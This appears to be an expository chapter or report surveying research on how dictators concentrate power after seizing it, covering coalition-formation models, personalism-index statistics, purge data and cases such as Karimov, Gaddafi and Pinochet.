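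Each exclusion also makes the next one easier, because the leader fills the vacant post with someone who owes him their career. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence as a common pattern in dictatorships. A loyal but mediocre intelligence chief may serve the country badly but still suit Adan, who worries less about missing a foreign spy than about a capable subordinate with friends in the officer corps.

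Colonels who agree about everything can still fail to act, for a reason that has nothing to do with factions. Any one of them might be able to stop Adan by confronting him, but each would prefer a colleague to take the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Let stopping him be worth 10 to every colonel and let confronting him cost 4 to whoever does it. A lone colonel would certainly act. If n colonels each decide independently and in the same way, the chance that nobody acts is

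(4/10)^(n/(n − 1))

which comes to 16 percent for two colonels and 29 percent for four. Adding capable people to the ruling circle makes it *less* likely that anyone resists. The formula probably exaggerates the effect, because colonels who move together share the danger and can talk beforehand. Still, an observer who counts the powerful people around a leader and concludes that he must be well constrained could be wrong even if every one of them is as powerful as he looks.

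### Karimov and the regional networks in Uzbekistan

Islam Karimov became head of the Communist Party in Uzbekistan, then a Soviet republic, in June 1989, just after deadly riots had discredited his predecessor. He had spent the previous three years running the southern province of Kashkadarya and had no large following in the capital. By most accounts this helped him, because regional patronage networks were competing for posts and cotton money, and each feared a strong leader from a rival network more than a weak one from outside. Two of his main backers were Shukrullo Mirsaidov, a former mayor of Tashkent, and Ismoil Jurabekov, whose connections were in the Samarkand region.

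In March 1990 the republic's parliament elected Karimov president, and Mirsaidov became head of the government. Eight months later Karimov took direct charge of the cabinet and Mirsaidov received the new post of vice president, a grander title with less power. In the autumn of 1991 a large group of deputies openly criticised Karimov for concentrating power, and many observers believed Mirsaidov was behind them. Karimov won a direct presidential election in December, officially with 86 percent of the vote, and abolished the vice presidency in January 1992. Mirsaidov soon left the government, and prosecutors later charged him.

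Jurabekov kept high office through most of the 1990s and lost his last important post only in 2004. Karimov never had to face both men and their networks at once, and while he removed one, the other still had a good deal to lose.

He also controlled the money and posts that the networks were competing for. The state bought cotton from the farms at low fixed prices and sold it abroad, so whoever ran the state could decide which regions did well. From early 1992 the president appointed the regional governors, and he dismissed them often. If he dismissed the governor of Fergana, the governor of Samarkand had no reason to rebel and might see one of his own allies get the vacant post.

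Karimov's need for supporters shrank as well. In 1989 he could not have taken the job without Moscow's approval, and Moscow could have dismissed him later. So until 1991 Moscow could, in principle, have enforced a bargain among Uzbekistan's leaders. Uzbekistan abolished the vice presidency within weeks of the Soviet Union's end. The timing fits the idea that the lack of an outside enforcer matters, though not perfectly, because Karimov had taken over the cabinet more than a year earlier.

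The sequence fits divide and rule better than a hidden power grab. Karimov took over the cabinet and abolished his deputy's post through public acts that every member of the elite could read about. Mirsaidov lacked partners willing to act with him, and perhaps the means to act. This interpretation calls for some caution, because much of what outsiders know about the bargains between the networks comes from interviews and rumour, and people who explain politics through regional clans can fit almost any dismissal into the pattern. The public record of posts created, filled and abolished is more reliable, and it shows that Karimov dealt with his backers one at a time. He ruled until his death in 2016.

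### Why a group can shrink and then stop

Jurabekov's patience in 1992 looks shortsighted, since a president who could discard one backer could discard another. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies what happens when everyone anticipates this. A later version appeared in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

Each member has a fixed amount of power, which can stand for soldiers, money or followers. Members who together hold more than half of the total power can permanently remove the rest. Those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each member prefers a smaller and weaker group, as long as he survives in it. Members think ahead but cannot make binding promises.

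Under these rules, a group is stable unless some of its members are strong enough to remove the others and would form a stable group afterwards. The second condition matters more, because a member gains nothing by helping to expel a colleague if he will be expelled next.

Suppose a ruling group has three members, A, B and C, with power 3, 4 and 5. Removing a member requires more than half of the total power of 12, so any two members can remove the third. But if A and B expelled C, B would hold more than half of the remaining power and would expel A. A can foresee this and refuses to take part. The weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason, so all three stay.

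If a member with power 10 joins, he is twice as strong as anyone else. The group's total power is then 22, and a winning side needs more than 11.

| Who removes the others | Their combined power | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 and one partner | 13, 14 or 15 | The 10 outweighs his partner and removes him |
| The 10 and two partners | 17, 18 or 19 | The 10 outweighs both partners together and removes them |
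| The 3, the 4 and the 5 | 12 | Nothing, because the trio is stable |

The other three remove the strongest man because they can safely join each other, but none of them can safely join him. With power 13, he could have removed all three by himself. With 10, he needs a partner, but he is strong enough to be a threat to any partner he might find. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in some cases, including this one, the most powerful individual ends up outside the ruling coalition.

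The same reasoning, applied to members whose power is nearly but not exactly equal, gives a curious list of stable sizes:

- One member is stable, since there is nobody left to remove him.
- Two are not, because the slightly stronger one has more than half the power.
- Three are stable, because any two could remove the third but wouldn't last as a pair.
- Four are not, because three of them can remove the fourth and then stop.
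- Five and six are unstable too. Three members can hold more than half the power in a group of either size, and three is a stable number.
- Seven are stable. It takes at least four to remove the rest, and groups of four, five or six would go on to break up.

The next stable size is fifteen, since every stable size is one less than a power of two. A junta that starts with five nearly equal officers should therefore narrow quickly to three and stay there.

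The three who form a majority can be the weakest members of the group. If Adan has a power of 14, Brem 13, Casto 12, Dorr 11 and Elek 10, a majority needs more than 30, and the three weakest have 33 between them. With spoils divided in proportion to power, Elek would get 30 percent in that trio but only 27 percent if he joined Adan and Brem. Casto, Dorr and Elek therefore remove the two strongest officers, including the general who chairs the council, and the group narrows without anyone concentrating power in his own hands.

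The exact sizes shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on the threshold assumed for removing colleagues. If removal required more than 60 percent of the group's power instead of more than half, the stable sizes for nearly equal members would begin 1, 2, 4 and 7. No junta's constitution sets such a threshold, and nobody can measure an officer's power to within a few percent. Even if the threshold changes, members' fear of what would follow the first expulsion can still hold a group together.

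Acemoglu and colleagues use the majority rule to make a testable prediction that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Simply counting juntas would be a weak test, because many countries have an army, a navy and an air force. When the three services take power together, as in Argentina in 1976, their commanders form a three-person junta for reasons unrelated to game theory.

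The more serious limitation is that power is fixed in the model, so no member can use an office to gain more of it, as Karimov did. Suppose the strongest member of the trio with powers of 3, 4 and 5 gradually builds up his power. The membership stays the same until he has more than 7, when he outweighs the other two together and can remove both. The trio would then go straight to one-man rule without first becoming a duo. The two weaker members could have expelled him when he had 6, but the member with 3 could then have been removed by the member with 4. The fear of this keeps the trio stable, but it also protects the strongest member while he gains power.

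### Where the accounts disagree

These accounts are partly compatible, since a leader may divide his partners, hide some of his actions and also benefit from their distrust of each other. But the accounts lead to different expectations about an individual group.

| | Svolik | Geddes and colleagues | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The leader's power over his allies, even if nobody leaves | The leader's share of power and spoils, and often the membership too | The membership, while each person's power stays the same |
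| What makes it possible | Allies are unsure what the leader is doing | Factions bargain with him separately | A subgroup can expel the others and then stay together |
| Who is most at risk | The leader while he is contested, his allies afterwards | Partners the leader can cheaply replace | Often the strongest members, including the leader |
| Where it ends | The leader falls or becomes established | One-man rule if the factions stay divided | A stable circle, which may have one member or several |

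Who removes people from the circle is a more useful test than the order in which they leave, because a leader in any of the accounts might begin with his strongest colleague. Adan, for example, has an obvious motive to get rid of Brem before Elek. If several weaker officers repeatedly act together against the strongest one and then go on governing as equals, that supports Acemoglu and colleagues. If the leader dismisses people one by one while the others look on, that supports Geddes and colleagues.

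If uncertainty about a leader's actions protects him, his early gains should be hard to see, and he should act openly only once he is secure. But Karimov took over Uzbekistan's cabinet publicly and early, in 1990, when Moscow could still dismiss him. That counts against uncertainty as the main explanation there, though one country can't settle the question. A better test would compare juntas that are equally divided but differ in how regularly their councils meet. Regular meetings should slow the leader more if members lack information than if they distrust one another's promises.

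Svolik's account also implies that a leader's risk of losing office to his own allies should fall the longer he lasts, because more and more of the survivors are established. But the average risk would also fall if no leader gained power after his first day and some were simply stronger than others from the start, because the weak ones would lose office early and the strong ones would remain. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to follow the same leaders from year to year and check whether their control increased before they became safe. The yearly personalism scores make this possible.

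Accidental or natural deaths might offer the best test of these explanations, because they change the size of a ruling group without being part of anyone's strategy. Acemoglu and colleagues' theory implies that if one member of a stable trio dies, the stronger survivor should remove the weaker, since two nearly equal partners can't last. If one member of a stable council of seven dies, the others should expel three more. Svolik's account gives no reason to expect purges at those particular sizes. It suggests that the leader gains if the dead man was one of the people best able to organise a rebellion. Under the divide-and-rule explanation, the leader should gain if the dead man had been holding the other factions together.

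That test would require dated lists of each inner circle's members, because the personalism index doesn't track the circle's size. The index is much better suited to testing the accounts in which the leader gains power at his allies' expense, though a rise in it would fit both Svolik's explanation and that of Geddes and colleagues.

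## How often first leaders concentrate power, and how quickly

Geddes and colleagues found that about 41 percent of first leaders increased their personal power during their first three years in office. This is the best single base rate available for a group that has just taken power, but it measures change in a leader's power rather than the level. It includes leaders who went from almost no personal control to a moderate amount, and excludes those who dominated their partners from the first day and stayed at that level.

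### Two shares with different denominators

Geddes and colleagues also report that 28 percent of leaders made high gains in their first three years. The two figures cover different people, so they are not a looser and a stricter count of the same group.

| | 41 percent | 28 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders covered | First leaders only | 312 leaders, first and later, who lasted more than three years |
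| Result counted | Personal power increased in the first three years | The index rose a lot in the first three years |
| Numerical cutoff | None published | None published |

The 13-point difference between the two percentages is therefore not the share of leaders who made small gains. About 165 of the 312 leaders (53 percent) were first leaders, and about 87 of the 312 made high gains. Geddes and colleagues don't report how many of those 87 were first leaders, and the published numbers fit two readings. If both counts used the same cutoff, and 41 percent of first leaders passed it, then about 68 of the 87 were first leaders and about 19 were among the 147 later leaders, or about one in eight later leaders. If "a lot" was the stricter test, the share of first leaders who made high gains was below 41 percent.

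It is also unclear whether the 41 percent covers first leaders who fell within the three years. If it leaves them out, the share of all new first leaders who gained control is probably lower, since those who fell early had little time to gain it. Even if the coders made no mistakes, chance gives the share a margin of error of between six and eight percentage points either way, depending on whether it is based on 280 first leaders, one for each regime, or only 165. "Around two in five" is about as precise as the evidence allows, and the rate varies a good deal with how united the group was before it took power.

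### The size of the gains

These shares don't reveal how much control a typical leader gained. To estimate that, Geddes and colleagues fit a regression to the yearly scores on the personalism index:

Personalism = α + β₁·ln(t) + β₂·F + β₃·F·ln(t) + γ + ε

Here t is the number of years the leader has been in office, and F is 1 for a first leader and 0 for a later one. The γ term is a separate adjustment for each five-year period, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. In a leader's first year ln(t) is zero, so β₂ is the initial gap between first and later leaders. By year t, a later leader has gained β₁·ln(t) and a first leader (β₁ + β₃)·ln(t), so β₃ measures how much faster first leaders gain control.

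The regression adjusts for time period because historians may know more about who ran the secret police in 2005 than in 1955. Without the adjustments, better information could look like more personal power in the results.

A second version gives each leader his own starting level, called a leader fixed effect. These fixed effects replace β₂, because whether someone is a first leader never changes during his rule. The regression then compares each leader only with himself in other years.

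| Average rise in the index | First leaders | Later leaders |
|---|---|---|
| First three years, all leaders pooled | Nearly 0.15 | Less than half as much |
| First three years, each leader compared with himself | Almost 0.09 | Less than 0.02 |
| Years four to ten, each leader compared with himself | 0.07 | About half as much |

The pooled figure is larger because the pooled regression also reflects differences between leaders. Suppose Adan starts at 0.2 and loses office within a year, while a dictator in a neighbouring country starts at 0.5 and stays in office with the same score. The average score of sitting dictators rises from 0.35 to 0.5, although neither man gained any control. Comparing each leader with his own earlier score avoids this problem, so 0.09 is the better estimate of how much control a first leader gains in three years.

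First leaders' scores for concentration of power rose by about 0.03 a year early on, and by about 0.01 a year between years four and ten. The equation builds in some slowing because it uses a logarithm, which adds the same amount each time t doubles, so a leader would gain as much between years two and four as between years one and two, whatever the data looked like. But Geddes and colleagues estimated the later period separately. If first leaders had kept up their early pace, they would have added about 0.18 between years four and ten. They added 0.07, so the slowdown is real, at least on average and among leaders who lasted that long.

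### Why later leaders gain less

Geddes and colleagues attribute the first leader's advantage to the inexperience of the rest of the ruling group. Its members know how to command troops, fight an insurgency or run a party, but few have ever bargained inside the inner circle of a dictatorship. The new leader can start spending state money, appointing officials and issuing decrees the day after the seizure, and the others may take a while to see where some of his decisions will lead. A successor has to win over people who have already seen a leader do this, so he needs to promise them a larger share of power. By then, some of them may have formed disciplined networks that can hold him to that promise.

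This is plausible, but the estimates don't establish it, because they measure gains and many successors start from a high level. Kim Il-sung's son and grandson, for example, kept North Korea's extreme concentration of power. A leader who inherits a score near 1 has almost nothing left to gain, so a regression on gains makes him look weak. One of the eight indicators also favours first leaders, since a ruler who inherits a working support party has less reason to found another. Some of the first leader's advantage may therefore reflect leaders' starting scores and the choice of indicators. For forecasting what will happen in a new group, the cause matters less than the size of the gain, because the group's leader will be a first leader.

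Early gains also tend to lead to further gains. Among leaders who lasted into a fourth year, those with high gains in the first three added more than 0.06 to their scores between years four and ten. Those who had gained nothing early added less on average. Geddes and colleagues read this as support for Svolik's argument that each successful power grab makes the next one easier.

Lasting differences between leaders could produce the same pattern. If Adan's colonels distrust one another, he will probably gain control in year two and again in year seven, even if the first gain did not help cause the second. Leader fixed effects remove differences in how much control leaders usually have, but not in how fast they usually gain it. Showing that one gain causes the next would require an event that changed a leader's early power by chance.

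A leader who doesn't concentrate power in his first three years may still do so by year fifteen. Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, discusses Mahathir Mohamad, who became prime minister of Malaysia in 1981. His party made decisions collectively and had a long record of supporting candidates without letting them dominate it. Mahathir worked around these limits by making personal appointments, changing the party's rules and creating new channels for making policy. His dominance was clearest only between 1997 and 1999, when he survived a financial crisis and removed his deputy. Vladimir Putin was likewise much more constrained in the early 2000s than a decade later. Both men were successors rather than first leaders, and two cases don't overturn an average.

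Cheung thinks authoritarian leaders concentrate power in small steps, each of which makes a bolder one possible. To test this, she classified the strategies of 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004 and fitted a Markov model, in which the chance of a leader's next strategy depends on the current one. Leaders' current strategies helped predict their later ones, beyond what outside circumstances could explain.

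### Which steps rulers take first

A rise in the index from 0.3 to 0.5 could mean that the leader packed the officer corps with friends or that he took over the party committee. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* traces the order in which the index's eight indicators appeared under 466 dictators, both first and later leaders, between 1950 and 2010. It tracks a ruler's moves within government and party separately from his moves within the armed forces.

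The table lists the most common opening moves. The last column gives the share of rulers who made no further move on the same side.

| Side | Opening move | Rulers | Made it in their first year | Made no second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and party | Control of appointments | 166 | 83% | 70% |
| | New support party | 17 | 24% | 82% |
| | Rubber-stamp executive | 13 | 69% | 92% |
| | Control of the party executive | 13 | 46% | 77% |
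| Armed forces | Control of promotions | 139 | 84% | 69% |
| | Promotions and security apparatus together | 46 | 91% | 72% |
| | Promotions and purges together | 43 | 95% | 74% |
| | Control of the security apparatus | 42 | 81% | 60% |
| | Loyal paramilitary | 10 | 70% | 60% |
| | Purges of officers | 7 | 100% | 57% |

Most rulers start by deciding who gets which job. Of the 287 rulers in the table, 228 took control of military promotions among their first steps. Only seven started by imprisoning or killing officers without also promoting loyal ones, and they lasted less than four years on average. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda suggest that a sensible dictator fills important posts with loyalists before purging anyone, because a purge can provoke colleagues who are still strong enough to remove him.

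Rulers who take a second step usually do so years after the first. Twenty rulers who began with promotions later purged officers, after five years on average, and eleven took over the security apparatus after about six. On the civilian side, the most common sequence was to control appointments and then found a party, which twenty-eight rulers did with an average gap of six years. Fidel Castro, who was quicker than most, was making loyalty appointments in 1959 and had brought Cuba's revolutionary factions into one organisation under his leadership by 1961. Alfredo Stroessner controlled appointments in Paraguay by his third year but his party's decisions only by his thirteenth.

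About seven in ten of the rulers in the table never took a second step on the same side. Some took their next step on the other side, and others may have lost power too soon to take one, since half of all dictators in the data were gone within five years, before the typical second step. The figure therefore doesn't show how often colleagues stopped a ruler. Early exits also affect the finding that rulers who purged officers as a second step lasted 16 years on average. A ruler had to survive six or seven years to carry out a purge at that point, so his tenure was bound to be longer than the average dictator's whether or not the purge helped him. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda leave open whether personal control prolongs a dictator's rule.

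Ninety-three of the 466 dictators, or 20 percent, never made any of the eight moves, although the chapter's conclusion gives the share as 18.6 percent. Two of the 93 ruled for a long time, Leonid Brezhnev for 18 years in the Soviet Union and Sangoulé Lamizana for 14 years in what is now Burkina Faso. The other 91 averaged only 2.7 years in office. About 75 other dictators made one move, and nearly two-thirds of the 466 made at least two.

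About 80 percent of dictators made at least one move towards personal control, but only 41 percent of first leaders increased their power in their first three years. Moves after the third year explain part of the gap, but most first moves happen very early. If Adan already controls appointments and promotions when coders first record his behaviour, those gains are part of his starting score, and he can go three years without any measured increase. Some rulers also inherit this control from a predecessor. The regression, too, measures gains only from the first year onwards. It probably understates how much control first leaders gain after the seizure, because their most active months may come before the measurement begins.

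### How long the growth continues

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that average personalism rises quickly in a ruler's first years and slows after about 20 years, while Geddes and colleagues find a slowdown after year three. Both results can be right, because the average in the first study covers only the rulers still in office at each point. Weak rulers tend to leave early, so the average among the survivors can keep rising after most of them have stopped gaining control.

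The leaders who survive that long are also few and unusual. The average dictator lasts less than nine years. Among first leaders who survived at least three years, Geddes and colleagues find that those with early control scores in the top third of the index lasted 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third. The medians were 11.5 and 4 years. The 20-year curve therefore shows far more growth than most rulers stay in power long enough to achieve.

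During a dictator's first 20 years in power, control over the armed forces and control over government and party rise roughly in parallel, though new dictators put somewhat more effort into controlling the military. Those who rule longest end with very high control over the armed forces but only partial control over civilian institutions, which fits the idea that a ruler deals first with the people who could remove him by force.

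### Steady growth or sudden jumps

The average gain of 0.09 over three years must combine leaders who gained a good deal with others who gained nothing or lost ground. Few can have gained power slowly and steadily, because coders record each indicator as a change from one year to the next, and in the invented scoring of Adan, control of appointments alone was worth 0.20. If the 59 percent of first leaders who didn't increase their power had stayed exactly level, the other 41 percent would have gained about 0.22 on average.

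The regression can't distinguish small gains by many leaders from large gains by a few. Ten leaders who each gain 0.09 produce the same average as two who gain 0.45 and eight who gain nothing. The regression also can't show how quickly each leader gained power. If one leader jumps in year two, another in year five and a third in year nine, their average rises gradually even though each leader's gain came in a single jump.

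Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin find in *The Rush to Personalize* that large and fairly rapid increases in personalism follow failed coups. A failed coup shows the dictator which colleagues are dangerous and gives him both a reason and an opportunity to act against them. In Libya, for example, Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 with a council of twelve officers and governed through it for several years. Even after five years, the regime looked fairly collective. In 1974 he gave up his administrative duties and seemed to be losing influence. The next year, members of the council and other officers tried to overthrow him and failed. He then cut the council from twelve members to five, abolished it in 1977 and began filling sensitive military posts with members of his own tribe.

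If a leader's control grows a little every year, the number of years since the seizure is a good guide to how far power has narrowed. If it mostly jumps after crises, whether the leader has survived a challenge is a better guide, and a group that has shared power peacefully for four years may still lose it after a single failed plot. The evidence partly supports both patterns. In most dictatorships, leaders gain control of appointments early and with little conflict, while failed coups account for some of the largest increases in control.

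### How many leaders end up ruling alone

Cheung describes a personalist leader as someone who has become essentially the only decision-maker. Most of the leaders who gained power in the first three years were probably still far from that. The average score across dictatorships is about 0.37, and most first leaders start lower. A first leader who started at 0.37 and made the average gains for ten years would finish at about 0.53, around the middle of the scale.

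Other leaders dominate from the start, so their scores show no rise. Suharto faced very few constraints when he took power in Indonesia. Assassinations had recently removed much of the army's top command, and he had no ruling party to bargain with until he created one. A count of rising scores could miss him, even though he is an example of one man ending up in charge.

No published study seems to report the share of seizure groups, regimes or first leaders that ever crossed a high threshold on the index. The closest figures come from CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, which puts personalist dictatorships at 23 percent of all autocracies in 1988 and 40 percent in 2010. These are shares of the regimes that existed in a given year, so they depend on how long each kind lasts as well as how often it arises. If half of all new dictatorships became personalist but those lasted five years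 while the rest lasted fifteen, only a quarter of the regimes at any given time would be personalist.

The 41 percent figure probably overestimates the share of first leaders who achieve one-man rule within three years, because it includes modest gains. It isn't a strict upper limit, since it can leave out leaders like Suharto, and it can't be used to limit the share who get there after ten or twenty years. A researcher could calculate a better figure from the yearly scores, which are public on the same site as the *Ruling Party Personalism Data Set*. The most useful calculation would fix a cutoff in advance, preferably based on particular behaviours, and give the share of first leaders who crossed it by years three, five and ten. It would separate out those who were already above the cutoff when they took office.

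## What happens to the people who helped seize power

A leader's score on the personalism index can rise whether he jails his old partners or they all keep their seats, so researchers have to follow the partners individually to find out what happened to them. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) follows 289 people who sat on 32 ruling bodies, mostly military councils, between 1948 and 2000. Each body governed after a coup that replaced the whole ruling group. The first leaders purged 31 of these people, or 11 percent. Officers who had helped plan the coup were much more likely to be purged than officers who had not.

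### What the 11 percent covers

A member counts as purged only if the dictator expels him from the ruling body and he loses every other post that carries political power. Goldring and Matthews record forced resignations separately. Including the five forced resignations raises the total to 36 people, or 12 percent.

This definition leaves out some people who lost nearly all their influence. Babrak Karmal, one of the main plotters of Afghanistan's 1978 communist coup, lost his politburo seat in a factional fight and went to Prague as ambassador. He isn't among the 31 because he stayed on the party's Central Committee.

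The count also stops when the first leader leaves office. Anyone still on the ruling body at that point counts as not purged, even if the next leader purged him. The 11 percent is therefore the share of members whom a first leader purged before losing power. Of the 31 leaders (one of them headed two of the bodies), 12 lasted less than a year, and one in the Dominican Republic lasted a day, so the share would probably be higher if every leader had stayed for ten years. The yearly rate, which depends less on how long leaders lasted, was about 3 percent (31 purges in 998 person-years of membership).

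Goldring and Matthews chose the ruling bodies for variety and for the quality of the surviving records, not at random. Five regimes account for 126 of the 289 people, including 33 from Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council. The main results changed little when the researchers dropped each body in turn, so they don't depend on any single country.

### Plotters, other officers and civilians

The data record whether each person played a major part in planning or carrying out the coup, and whether he had recently held a leading post in the armed forces or security services. In the table, "officer" means anyone who had recently held such a post.

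| Member of the ruling body | People | Purged | Share | 95% range | Estimated risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, key plotter | 82 | 14 | 17% | 10–27% | 6.4% |
| Officer, not a key plotter | 114 | 4 | 4% | 1–9% | 0.5% |
| Civilian, key plotter | 9 | 1 | 11% | 2–44% | About 3% |
| Civilian, not a key plotter | 84 | 12 | 14% | 8–23% | 4.9% |

The ranges show how much chance could have changed each share if rulers had decided every case separately. But a ruler who removes one ally may well remove that man's friends too, so the real uncertainty is larger.

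The yearly risks come from a regression:

Purge = φ·C + ζ·P + γ·C·P + controls

C is 1 for an officer and P is 1 for a key plotter. The controls include the member's time on the body, the leader's time in office and personalism, and earlier purges and failed coups. The full version also compares people under the same leader. Its estimates are −0.04 for φ, −0.02 for ζ and 0.08 for γ.

Among officers, those who helped plan the coup face a yearly risk about six percentage points higher (ζ + γ) than those who didn't. Among people who played no major part in the coup, officers face a risk about four points lower (φ) than civilians. Both differences are significant at the 95 percent level. The estimate of γ, which measures how much more plotting raises an officer's risk than a civilian's, has a standard error of 0.04 and is significant only at the 90 percent level. There are only nine civilian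 plotters, too few to settle whether plotting raises officers' risk more.

If the yearly risks stayed constant, a ruler who lasted five years would purge 28 percent of the officers who had plotted with him and 2 percent of the other officers. The higher risk for plotters is the firmer of the two main results, because the lower risk for officers was no longer statistically significant when Goldring and Matthews added national income, population, protests and assassination attempts to the regression.

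They explain the pattern by what a ruler gains and loses from each purge. He needs officers to protect him from protesters, rebels and foreign armies, so losing one leaves him less secure. But an officer who planned the coup has shown that he is willing to overthrow a leader, and he has a strong claim to a share of power. This explanation is plausible, though the regression can't prove it. Key plotters tended to get important posts after the coup, and a ruler may have removed some of them because they commanded the army, regardless of their role in the coup. Rulers may also have spared other officers because they feared their troops, rather than because they needed them.

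The theory predicted that civilian plotters would be most at risk, since they had shown the same willingness to seize power but had no troops to offer. However, eight of the nine escaped a purge. Five of those eight were in Czechoslovakia, where civilians from the Communist Party ran the 1948 takeover and then governed through their own party. Purging the civilian plotters there would have meant purging much of the leadership.

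In Chile, the four service chiefs who took power in 1973 at first had one vote each, made decisions unanimously and planned to rotate the chair. Augusto Pinochet, the first chairman, pressed the others into dropping rotation and accepting majority rule. The air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, resisted, and there were rumours that air force officers wanted to make him president. Pinochet demanded that Leigh resign and, when he refused, expelled him from the junta and the air force in 1978.

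Leigh was unusual, since five out of six officers who had plotted a coup escaped a full purge under the first leader. Adan has four fellow plotters. If each had a 17 percent chance of being purged, independently of the others, Adan would have about an even chance of purging at least one of them and less than a one in a thousand chance of purging all four. First leaders gain personal control in around two in five cases, so many of them must do so without expelling most of their original partners.

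### Purging while a coup is unlikely

Leigh fell five years after the coup, but *Brothers in Arms No Longer* doesn't break down purges by year in office. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) has better evidence on timing. It uses news reports to record military purges under 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003. Unlike *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, it includes demotions and covers only people with access to armed force, such as generals and defence ministers. The ruler must also have a political motive, so dismissing a general for incompetence doesn't count, and neither does punishing officers who fought against the new ruler during the coup.

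Rulers purged the military in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10 percent. The data first appeared in Sudduth's dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013), written under her earlier surname, Koga. She calculated there that about 37 percent of the dictators purged the military at least once. Saddam Hussein had the most purges, with 13. Of the 21 most frequent purgers, 15 led regimes that Geddes and colleagues label at least partly personalist. But rulers who stay longer have more years in which to purge, so this overlap doesn't show that purges made them dominant.

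A purge is dangerous because the officers who expect to lose by it can strike first. In Sudduth's model, a purge weakens them only after a delay, once the replacements have taken control of their units. Let p₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed today, and p₂ the chance that it would succeed later if there were no purge. A purge of size c cuts the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The officers tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves them at least as strong as they are now:

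p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁

The largest purge that the ruler can get away with is therefore c = p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose the colonels who helped Adan seize power have a 20 percent chance of overthrowing him this year but would have a 60 percent chance in three years. He can purge enough of them to cut their later chance to 20 percent. They can see exactly what he is doing, but they let it happen because a coup now would be no more likely to succeed than a coup later. If their chance were already 60 percent this year, any purge would provoke a coup.

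The ruler must also gain more from the purge than he loses by it. He has to offer his officers at least what they could expect from a coup, so weakening them reduces the share he must give them to keep them loyal. If winning a coup is worth 0.9 of the spoils to the colonels, Adan can satisfy them with 0.18 after the purge instead of 0.54. He will purge if he loses less than the difference, 0.36, by doing so.

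In Sudduth's account, officers are weak at first and stronger later mainly because a successful coup shows everyone that enough armed men support the new ruler. An officer who dislikes the ruler can't tell how many colleagues would join a second coup, and the first one gives him reason to expect few. As the months pass, supporters fall out with the ruler over money or policy, and the coup becomes a less reliable sign of his support. The ruler therefore has a limited time to purge officers. Such a purge can be public, whereas Svolik's explanation depends on the ruler hiding his power grabs.

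In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in 1969 and then dismissed three members of the Free Officers' group that had brought him to power. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, launched a coup, but other officers refused to join him. The coup failed, and Nimeiry had him executed.

Sudduth's estimates compare rulers who came to power by coup with other dictators in the same year in office. A value of 1 in the table would mean equal odds for both groups.

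| Year in office | Odds of losing power to a coup | Odds of purging the military | Odds of a purge, leaving out allies of the old government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In his first year, a ruler who came to power by coup has about a third of the usual odds of falling to another coup and three times the usual odds of purging the military. The last column is the most relevant to the people who helped seize power, because it excludes the most obvious victims, the friends of the previous government. The pattern is weaker in that column but still clear.

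The purge estimates are more precise than the coup estimates. For the first year, the 95 percent range is 1.9 to 4.8 for purges and 0.11 to 0.96 for coups. Rulers who took power by coup purge significantly more often until about their sixth year, but their lower risk of a coup is significant only until about their third. Either the lower coup risk ends before the increased purging does, or there were too few successful coups to detect a smaller difference.

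Sudduth also tested the theory with changes in coup risk within each country. When a ruler's predicted risk of falling to a coup was one percentage point lower than normal for his country, his odds of purging were about 11 percent higher, with a range from 2 to 21 percent. The predicted risk is based partly on how the ruler took power and how long he had ruled, so the test partly repeats the comparison in the table and is weaker support for the theory than it looks.

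Her coup category also includes officers who replaced a leader but kept his regime, so not all of these rulers are first leaders. The effect may be stronger for first leaders alone. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth argues that leaders who overthrow an entire regime show strength that can protect them from later removal by force.

### The case that frightened rulers purge most

Many scholars had expected the opposite. A ruler who fears a coup has the most to gain from removing the officers who might carry it out, so purges should peak when the danger does. There is real evidence for this:

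- Philip Roessler's research on sub-Saharan Africa describes rulers who excluded rival ethnic groups from government because they feared a coup. He argues that new leaders face an especially high threat.
- John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that a successful coup makes another one more likely for up to six years.
- Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer found that governments at greater risk of a coup do more to divide their armed forces into rival organisations.

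Sudduth objects that this view ignores the officers' response. In Uganda, President Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf in 1999 and lost power within hours. A ruler who fears his officers has a motive to purge them but also a good reason to wait. Still, Obote and Sharif didn't wait, so some rulers evidently misjudge the danger or think delay would be worse.

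Koga re-examined the evidence on divided armed forces and found that the countries with the highest scores on Belkin and Schofer's index of coup risk had no coups. Using her own estimate of risk, she found that a rise from 0 to 10 percent was followed by a fall in the paramilitary share of the armed forces, from 37 to 35.7 percent. This fall is so small that it weakens the older finding more than it supports hers, especially since, as she points out, many governments create paramilitaries to fight insurgents.

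Londregan and Poole's result is easier to reconcile with Sudduth's. A country that has just had a coup may be more prone to coups than a stable neighbour, even if its new ruler is safer than if he had taken office another way. Fear could explain why rulers want to purge, and the officers' temporary weakness could explain when they do it. Purges after failed coups fit both explanations, because a failed coup frightens the ruler and discourages the remaining plotters.

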